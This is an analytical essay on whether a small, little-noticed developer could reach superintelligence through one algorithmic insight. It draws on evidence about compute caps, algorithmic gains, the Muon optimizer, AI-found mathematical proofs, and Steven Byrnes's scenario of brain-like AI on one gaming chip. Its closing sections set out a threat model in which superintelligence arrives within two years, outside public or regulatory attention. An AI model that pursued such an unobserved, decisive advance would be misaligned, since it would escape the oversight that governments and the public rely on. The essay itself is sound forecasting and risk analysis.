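Some people who worry about dangerous AI want governments to cap the compute developers can use. Better algorithms weaken such a cap, because they let people do more with the compute they are allowed. Barnett therefore asked how many of the 36 discoveries a cap would have prevented. He considered limits on total operations, such as 10²¹ a month, and limits on the hardware anyone may own.

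Even very strict caps on compute would have stopped only about half of the thirty-six improvements. Researchers could have found the other half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on eight H100 chips, which now rent for about $16 an hour. The type of cap matters for some inventions, such as ZeRO, whose development would have stayed within any limit on operations but exceeded an eight-chip limit.

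Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries. He thinks governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

However, this method counts every invention equally. The Chinchilla experiments would have far exceeded a GPT-2-sized cap, but developers obeying that cap would have had little use for the result, which matters mainly for much larger models. A cap could also allow people to discover a method but prevent them from getting most of its benefit.

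### Two changes made most of the difference

Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that all the improvements to language models between 2012 and 2023 together produced a gain of 22,000.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from by training small language models with one improvement removed at a time. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain individually, and all of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, so improvements can partly duplicate one another.

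Two changes explained most of what was left, because their gains grew with the amount of compute. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion.

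For models trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical figure for notable models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360, the product of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from Chinchilla and 2.6 from everything else. Because gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for about 88% of the progress (ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88). Their group, MIT FutureTech, reported 91% in the first version of the study, which used the larger models of 2025 for this calculation.

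Small models benefited far less. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring. AI costs may therefore fall more slowly for someone with one machine than they do at the frontier.

Ho found this explanation plausible but the evidence for it weak. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The trend found in small models may change between those scales.

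He also thinks much of the progress came from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection. At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 data gave a gain of 12 over the 2019 data, while the newer recipes gave a gain of only 3.7. They caution that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, and that many recipe changes were meant to make very large training runs possible.

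### The same change on one chip and on ten thousand

Suppose someone finds a change with a gain of 1.05 on a training run that takes one day on one H100 chip. The run finishes 69 minutes early and saves $2.30 in rent, a difference that could easily be lost in the random variation between runs. Suppose also that the gain grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.2. A lab that trains on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses a million times as much compute, so its gain is 1.05 × 1,000,000^0.2, or about 16.6. The lab can finish in six days instead of 100 and save about $45 million.

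This growth is moderate compared with the transformer's. By Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, so it grew as the number of operations raised to a power of about 0.4.

Some useful changes even look harmful at first. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used nanoGPT, a compact public program for training models like GPT-2, to test several known improvements at two sizes:

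| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three "compute-independent" changes together | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Someone who tried multi-query attention only on the smaller model would have rejected it. It later became standard in several large models, mainly because it makes them generate text much faster. The three changes in the first row were supposed to help at any size, and they did, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Tests on small models can therefore lead a small developer to dismiss a change that would help a large model or to overestimate one that works best in a small model.

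In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

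The transformer doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its first experiments would cost about $60 today, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it already had a gain of 20 to 50 on translation at that scale. So even a scale-dependent improvement can be cheap to find if part of its benefit shows up early. The Chinchilla result is a better example of a discovery that depends on scale, since finding it took about 2,600 times as much compute as finding the transformer.

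### Muon: from a speed contest to very large models

The best recent example of a small group improving how companies train large models began with a race. In May 2024, a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and other contributors could train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s. Keller Jordan, in *modded-nanogpt*, challenged people to reach the same loss, 3.28 on unseen web text, in less time on the same hardware. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain of each next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. A training run at the original speed costs about $12.

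Jordan soon cut the time to 31.4 minutes by adjusting existing techniques. He then reached 24.9 minutes with a new optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change the parameters at each step of training. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid of numbers, or matrix:

1. The program calculates the gradient G, a matrix that shows how changing each parameter would affect the error.
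2. It adds G to a fading total of earlier gradients, called momentum: M = βM + G, where β is slightly below 1.
3. It "orthogonalises" M, which makes the different directions of change in the matrix about equally strong.
4. It moves the parameters a small step against the result, to reduce the error.

Without the third step, a few dominant directions would get most of the learning. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the step is meant to make the network learn in the rare directions too. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and then applies the formula 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ to the strength s of every direction five times in succession. Strengths of 1 and 0.01 both end up at about 0.70. Muon can do this with ordinary matrix multiplication, which graphics chips perform very quickly.

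*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) traces the idea behind Muon to Shampoo, an earlier optimizer, and to a 2022 method that orthogonalised the gradient before adding the momentum. Muon reversed those two steps and used the faster approximation. Changing the order of two existing steps is about as close to a missing gear as an improvement can be.

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. It also reports that models trained this way learned over 30% more from the same amount of text, while the running time increased by less than 3%. A model trained with Muon matched the full-size GPT-2 for $175 of computing.

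Large developers adopted Muon within about a year. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with it, and NVIDIA also lists GLM-5. Muon now comes with PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks.

Researchers disagree about how much Muon helps these large models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model trained with Muon, cites a finding that Muon matches AdamW with about half the operations, a gain of 2. Wen and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison. According to the online notes *Muon: A Scalable Matrix Orthogonalization Optimizer for LLM Training*, they measured a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 in models with up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion, and projected that the gain would vanish at 7 billion. Earlier comparisons may have overstated Muon's advantage by using a poorly tuned AdamW.

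Developers still choose Muon for models far larger than 7 billion parameters. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) gives two other reasons: training is more stable, and settings chosen on a small model work better on a large one. But Muon is also harder to use on large models, because each chip holds only part of a matrix and the chips have to gather the parts before they can orthogonalise it. The engineers who trained *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* roughly halved the time this step took by overlapping the communication with the calculations.

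If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a twofold gain equals about seven and a half months of progress, and a 1.1-fold gain about one month. With a twofold gain, a secretive developer could in principle have used Muon to overtake the best public models, but a small developer could not have paid for the new base model this required. Jordan and his colleagues published the method, so large companies got most of the benefit.

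### Hanson's case for many small lumps

Hanson argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one AI team could leap far ahead of the rest only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, with most of its value in a few large advances. He says that research on innovation generally finds most of the value in many small advances, and that computer science has followed this pattern so far. He accepts that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptions.

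Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. This DeepMind program learned Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and became much stronger than its predecessors. Hanson answered that one large earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would have impressed him more.

His main evidence comes from citations. Some papers get far more than others, but if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks nearly the same in most fields. If machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few giant advances, he would expect its citations to be more unequal than those of other fields.

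The weakness is that citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year might then attract the same share of citations whether it improved AI by 10% or tenfold. Hanson soon recognised this problem. He thought it unlikely, but suggested that patent values might be more directly relevant.

The speed contest supports him more directly, because it measures how much each improvement helped. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) records that contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025 through 21 separate changes, with an average speedup of 14% each. Later gains were tiny. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before one saved 0.6 seconds and brought the record to 81.2 seconds. The total speedup was 33-fold, and Muon's initial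 factor of 1.35 accounts for about 9% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The history of language models fits his view less well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone produced 72% of the progress at 2023 compute levels, which makes that progress extremely lumpy. Yet the transformer did not put one team permanently ahead. Google published the design in 2017, and everyone could use it by the time companies had bought enough compute for much of its value to appear.

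Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a passage that Josephson quotes that every frontier company regularly finds small gains of about a factor of 1.2, sometimes finds gains of about 2, and every once in a while finds one of about 10. About 13 of the small gains, multiplied together, would equal one of the largest. On this account, large single gains do exist, but the labs are finding them too.

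Hanson later said, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A small developer would probably need all three together to make a decisive jump. But one reader pointed out that the first two are likely to coincide, because an AI that could improve itself would have broad effects and might also advance suddenly.

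His forecasts about speed now look too slow. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records him saying that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. But this doesn't refute his argument about lumps, since many small improvements can also arrive quickly.

### Is the long tail peculiar to language models?

Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a new paradigm, thinks a good learning method needs fewer improvements than the history of language models suggests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that changes to the core method since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, add up to perhaps a tenfold gain. That is about 30% a year, much slower than the often-quoted rate of threefold a year.

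Byrnes attributes much of the remaining work to the particular needs of language models. Engineers have to make them handle longer texts, prepare better data for them to imitate and keep ever larger groups of chips working together. A reader supplied figures that support the last point. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity in 2019 and about 40% in 2024, so years of work had mostly kept efficiency from falling as systems grew. He also separates changes such as reasoning training, which add abilities rather than just making the same training cheaper.

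A recent project called nanochat shows how these improvements combine. In January 2026 Willison quoted Karpathy as saying that he could use it to beat the original GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speed contest. Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold reduction comes from multiplying a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient use of the hardware and 8 for better data.

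Byrnes expects a paradigm that would not get its abilities from human data and would need very little compute. Most of the work on data and large clusters would then disappear, and researchers could test each change quickly. He believes people usually get close to the best possible version of a method soon after they start working on it seriously. He associates this belief with Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could plausibly have nearly matched the machine learning of 2017 in three years. Christiano expects gradual progress overall, but Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion for a new paradigm. If few improvements remain after the crucial idea, whoever finds it would not need a large community to make them.

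The evidence for this is limited. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he doesn't consider the analogy with a future paradigm very strong. Other readers objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of changes, whereas recent models use dozens. One of these readers estimated the gain from Muon alone at about a factor of 2.

The speed contest partly supports both sides. Contestants all use a single machine and the same source of text, so neither large clusters nor better data can explain the long list of improvements. A new paradigm that ran on one machine might need a similarly long list. But most of the progress came quickly, as Byrnes would expect. Contestants made training 15 times faster in the first eight months and only 2.2 times faster in the next sixteen.

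A lone inventor might hand some of this work to AI agents. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest in 2026 and found them very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods. But the agents struggled to think of new ideas and needed people's latest records to keep improving. They would therefore suit someone who already had the crucial idea, though a lab could run far more of them.

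## An algorithm experts had missed: 3-SAT in 2026

In 2025, Byrnes answered the objection that if AGI were only one simple idea away, we might expect someone to have found it by now. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely leap ahead because of an idea that people could have had many years earlier, but he listed some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", which baseball players took up that year. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

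People had used wheels for more than five thousand years before Bernard Sadow patented his wheeled suitcase in 1972. The torpedo bat, which is thickest where the player most often hits the ball, required no new material or theory. However, few clever people were looking for a better suitcase, and hardly anyone knew that something like Bitcoin was possible. Rivals could also copy all three inventions as soon as they saw them. Bitcoin stayed ahead of its imitators because a currency is more useful when more people hold it, but a better learning algorithm would not have that protection.

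A harder test is a field where many experts know exactly what they are looking for. In October 2026, AI found an algorithm that theoretical computer scientists had missed for more than 25 years and most had thought impossible.

### Guest lists and the limits of computing

The algorithm solves a logic problem called 3-SAT. ERR's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* compares problems of this kind to planning a party for people with awkward demands. Suppose a host has three possible guests and three conditions:

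1. Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cara comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Bob comes, or Cara comes.
3. Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Cara stays away.

There are eight possible guest lists for three guests, and each condition rules out one. The first rules out an empty party, the second Ann alone, and the third Bob and Cara without Ann. Five lists remain, so the host can satisfy everyone. Computer scientists call each condition a clause and each guest a variable. Solving a 3-SAT problem means determining whether any choice of values satisfies every clause.

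With n variables there are 2^n choices, so 10 guests give 1,024 possible lists and 266 guests give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods avoid checking every list, and according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the best one known in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of about 10³⁰. The method refines a 1998 approach that goes through the variables in random order, works out a variable's value when the clauses force it, and otherwise guesses.

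You can also write 1.307^n as 2^(0.386n). Researchers had spent decades lowering the coefficient of n in that exponent, a little at a time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the coefficient cannot go below some value greater than zero. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps would disprove the hypothesis, because o(n) means a quantity that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. For large enough problems, such an algorithm would be faster than 2^(0.386n), 2^(0.001n) and every other bound of that form.

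### Two refutations with the same date

OpenAI announced on Monday 26 October that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) gives the same date for its core algorithm, which an internal Claude model found with no human input.

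Both algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The O allows for a constant multiplier. If that multiplier were 1, the exponent would shrink as follows:

| Number of variables | Exponent as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The fraction does fall towards zero, which is all that a refutation requires, but it falls extraordinarily slowly.

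Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's version works. In outline:

1. The algorithm splits the problem into K parts. Each part has a table showing which combinations of values are acceptable to it, and every pair of parts shares a string of bits on which the two must agree.
2. The goal is to multiply the table entries for each possible set of strings and add up the results. A valid solution contributes 1 and anything else contributes 0, so the total is the number of solutions.
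3. To avoid going through every set of strings, the algorithm replaces the tests for agreement with a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quicker to calculate.
4. Within each term it merges groups of parts, which leaves a smaller problem of the same form, and then it repeats the process.

A test on a single pair of bits illustrates the third step. The expression (1 + (−1)^x × (−1)^y)/2 equals 1 if x and y are the same and 0 if they differ. It puts x and y in separate factors, so a program can handle each one separately. Using the expression one bit at a time saves nothing, because it replaces two possible values with two terms. The savings come from identities that cover several pairs of parts at once.

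Each level of repetition squares the number of parts, K, and, with the best identities in Anthropic's paper, multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Four levels cut the exponent to a quarter, but a problem that started with four parts would then need more than four billion. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which explains the square root in the running time.

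### A simple idea with no practical use

The central trick extends a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 for multiplying matrices. With only three parts, the calculation in step 2 is a form of matrix multiplication. Strassen showed that you can multiply two small matrices with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight if you add and subtract the right combinations of entries, and that repeating the trick makes multiplying large matrices faster.

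Other people understood the new algorithms quickly. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Majdoddin, working alone with publicly available Claude models, had a paper with improvements ready four days after the announcements.

Majdoddin mainly studied how large a problem must be before the new method beats the old ones. For general 3-SAT, he estimates that Anthropic's published version wins only above 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. He lowered this to 2^(8.6 billion), which is still far more than the number of atoms in the universe. OpenAI's main algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than about 2^(11 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no method built on the same grid-like plan could win below about 2^6,000 variables, so better engineering won't make this approach practical.

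The damage to theory was limited too. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Researchers can then rule out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps, or the same with any other power below 1, but not every 2^o(n) algorithm. The algorithms also did not settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

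This weakens the comparison with AGI. A last straw would have to make AI enormously better on hardware that people own. An idea that powerful should be easier to notice than one that helps only on impossibly large inputs, because even a rough version might do something surprising in an experiment.

### Why specialists didn't find it

No one has established why specialists missed the algorithm, but one possible reason is that most of them believed the hypothesis and used it as a starting point for other work. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading expert, had doubted it, and he said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the refutation made him feel vindicated. But he had not found the algorithm either.

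The existing methods also led researchers away from the new algorithms. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, noted that all known approaches to SAT had a similar limit. For clauses of any fixed length, the exponent remained a constant fraction of n. Researchers improved these methods for decades without getting any closer to 2^o(n). The new algorithms count all solutions, which is generally harder than finding one, so a researcher trying to break the speed record had little reason to start with counting. Experiments would also have been discouraging, since the new method is slower than existing ones at every input size a computer can handle.

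A similar bias helped keep a conjecture by Paul Erdős, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, from being disproved until an OpenAI model found a counterexample. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus cites the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation that most people who worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief and tried to prove him right. Several experts told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof would have been mathematically far richer than a counterexample. The AI used existing tools. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that AIs can try known methods for longer, and in less promising places, without getting overwhelmed.

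This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. If most experts believe something is impossible, their failure to find it is weaker evidence against it than you would expect from their number. The same could be true of some approaches to AGI.

### The Riemann hypothesis, a less simple case

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, choosing the directions while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several existing techniques, and that Claude supplied important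 ideas for how to combine them.

The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Alpöge said the work had produced over 250,000 pages, and he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

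On present evidence the Riemann proof is intricate, though its line count exaggerates this. Claude also wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published the final steps of that proof in about 130 pages, so most of the code presumably spells out the earlier mathematics they relied on. The Riemann proof may likewise contain a fairly short argument.

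Even so, this discovery isn't much like the wheeled suitcase. Generations of excellent mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic had described an earlier attempt by Claude that failed but produced a new related result. Byrnes was right that a proof could exist without anyone having found it, but people missed this one because it was hard, and the last-straw argument depends on their having missed something easy.

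### How often discoverers have company

The two labs' identical dates are an extreme case of independent discovery, which is common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases in 1961. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more.

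Lists like these can't show how often a discoverer is alone, because they leave out every discovery made by only one person. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate it. He imagined blindfolded people reaching into an apple tree, where several people may grab the same apple and nobody touches some of the others. If each idea has m finders on average and they search independently, the chance that nobody finds a given idea is e^(−m), and the chance that exactly one person does is m × e^(−m).

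| Average finders per idea | Ideas that nobody finds | Share of found ideas with only one finder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 77% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% |

Merton's counts fit an average of about one discoverer per idea. At that rate, more than a third of the available ideas go unfound, and most of those found have a single discoverer. A lone developer could take some encouragement from this, but AI raises the average by adding many searchers. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once.

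The model is crude because it treats every idea as equally easy to find and every search as independent. Different companies' AI models learn from much the same text, so they probably search in similar places. That would produce more ties like the one over 3-SAT, but it would also leave more ideas that all the AI models miss. A person with unusual interests would have the best chance of finding one of those ideas.

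### Ten thousand agents, or one researcher and a model

OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A small developer with a million dollars could afford that many agent-hours only if each cost about $1.14 or less.

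The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge in a personal collaboration, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August they proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster announced it the night before OpenAI published. Both their proof and OpenAI's followed an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that infinite speeds can arise even with no outside force.

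Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Whoever is right, anyone who uses a lab's model to develop an idea has to send the idea to that lab's computers. A small developer who wants to keep the idea secret would have to rely on the lab's promises or use an open-weight model.

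The attack on HAWK is the most encouraging example for someone with little money. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (July 2026) describes how one researcher and a Claude model found an attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so breaking a 128-bit key would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

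Other finds have cost even less. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. At $2,000 each, a million dollars would pay for 500 attempts. But the search cost more than the successes alone suggest, because OpenAI also tried other major problems and failed, as the company's Noam Brown says in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

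These low prices are for using an existing model, and the labs use the best models first. The 3-SAT algorithms and the ten solutions all came from internal models. Paturi said in his interview that publishing a proof "does not provide equal access to the tools that produced it". Majdoddin's paper shows how much one person can do with public models, but he was improving a result that a lab had already announced.

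The labs' head start also strengthens the original objection over time. If an idea was still overlooked in 2025, only human researchers had missed it. With each year that labs search using thousands of agents, it becomes less likely that any simple idea those agents could find will be left for an outsider.

### Why a learning algorithm is harder to find

Mathematics suits this kind of search because checking an answer is quick. One independent program verified the entire Riemann proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and another took about 28 minutes. An AI can therefore produce many arguments, automatically discard the faulty ones and keep the one that works.

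No program can check a proposed learning algorithm in the same way. Nobody has a formal definition of general intelligence to check it against, and you can't tell from the code alone what a network will be able to do after training, so someone has to train it and test the result. If each trial costs $10,000, a small developer can afford 100, while a lab can run thousands. Failed trials can also mislead, as DeepSeek's first tests of reasoning training on small models did.

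AI can reduce the number of trials by suggesting better candidates, and mathematics can rule some of them out. But the cost of each trial still depends on how much computing the algorithm needs to show any sign of general ability. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip is enough to train human-level AI, an outsider could test many ideas, and the search would be much more like looking for a proof.

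## Human-level AI on one gaming chip: Steven Byrnes's scenario

In June 2025, Steven Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1*, the most detailed current version of the small-developer scenario. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies brain algorithms at Astera, a research institute. He expects superintelligence to come from a small group with a new kind of AI, little money and almost no public attention. He has in mind people who work with toy models and post their results online. His argument is a single-insight one because he thinks today's language models lack an essential ingredient that no small addition would supply.

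### The cortex as proof that a better method exists

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that start out more or less random and learn almost everything. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet people took up farming, computing and spaceflight without any change to this design. He concludes that a fairly simple learning method exists and that AI researchers haven't found it. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do. Byrnes argues that a complete theory would let someone write a program that does what people do, but the simulations so far are toy models.

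As an example of what language models lacked in 2025, Byrnes pointed out that no AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without people stepping in. Developers can extend a language model to a new kind of work by collecting data and building practice environments for it. But a person who wants to learn industrial design, or to control an unfamiliar robot, can work it out on their own, and Byrnes expects an AI that uses the brain's method to do the same.

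Some commenters on the essay doubted that the cortex is so different from today's AI. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The same commenter noted that several newer network designs match the transformer but none clearly beats it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another, who had modelled the structures beneath the cortex, thought those structures were what language models are missing. If so, AGI might be a language model with an added component. That component would be a last straw in the strict sense, and whoever owned the best language model would be in the best position to add it.

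### Why one chip might be enough

Byrnes had explained his hardware estimate in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 1 times a second. If each crossing is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming chip, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³.

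Byrnes considers this estimate a cautious upper limit, because a program could use the brain's method without simulating its neurons. For comparison, Nintendo's 1990 console ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it perfectly ran poorly on a computer a thousand times faster, but programs that ran the games well without copying the console exactly had worked on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes would therefore divide his estimate by perhaps 100, though he admits he offers no justification for that number.

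Memory is a weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after someone reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew some 9,000 books almost by heart. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, thinks memory would raise the number of chips needed for training to about 1,000. At two dollars an hour each, they would use up a small developer's million-dollar budget in three weeks.

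Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate was for three years after the method became widely known. The first version might need far more hardware, and by the time one chip was enough, the discoverer would have had rivals for years. Other forecasts of the computing power needed were much higher. In early 2023, the median forecast for human-level AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit.

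Training would also be cheap if the brain is a good guide. Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of engineering. In 2025 Byrnes estimated that training from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computation that the largest language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his AI would take about 2 × 10²², which would cost about $28,000 at the prices assumed earlier. One commenter put a human lifetime of learning at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, or about $420,000. A small developer could afford either, but a million dollars would pay for about 36 attempts at the lower price and only two at the higher.

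A single RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for even the run that needs less compute. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At the speed assumed earlier, ten H100s would take about 58 days, so his timeline also requires the run to be four times faster, which is a minor gap compared with the other uncertainties.

### From obscurity to superintelligence in two years

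Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once the new AI does something impressive that language models can't, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away. AI 2027, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years between the same two points. Byrnes expects the gap to last at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run crossing it within a week. Doing 30 person-years of work in two years would take 15 people, so a lone developer could finish in that time only if the true figure were near the bottom of his range.

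He bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model copies what people write, which makes it useful early but, in his view, limits it to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from scratch, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Nearly all the hard work would therefore come before it could do anything that seemed relevant to AGI. Once it reached human level, its developers could improve it by giving it more neurons, faster hardware or stronger curiosity, or by letting copies share what they learned.

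Until then, most people would ignore it. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI with enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses. The scenario's developers would need so little hardware that they wouldn't have to attract customers or investors, and their engineers would have more useful work to do than preparing a weak version for sale. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has put an earlier version to use.

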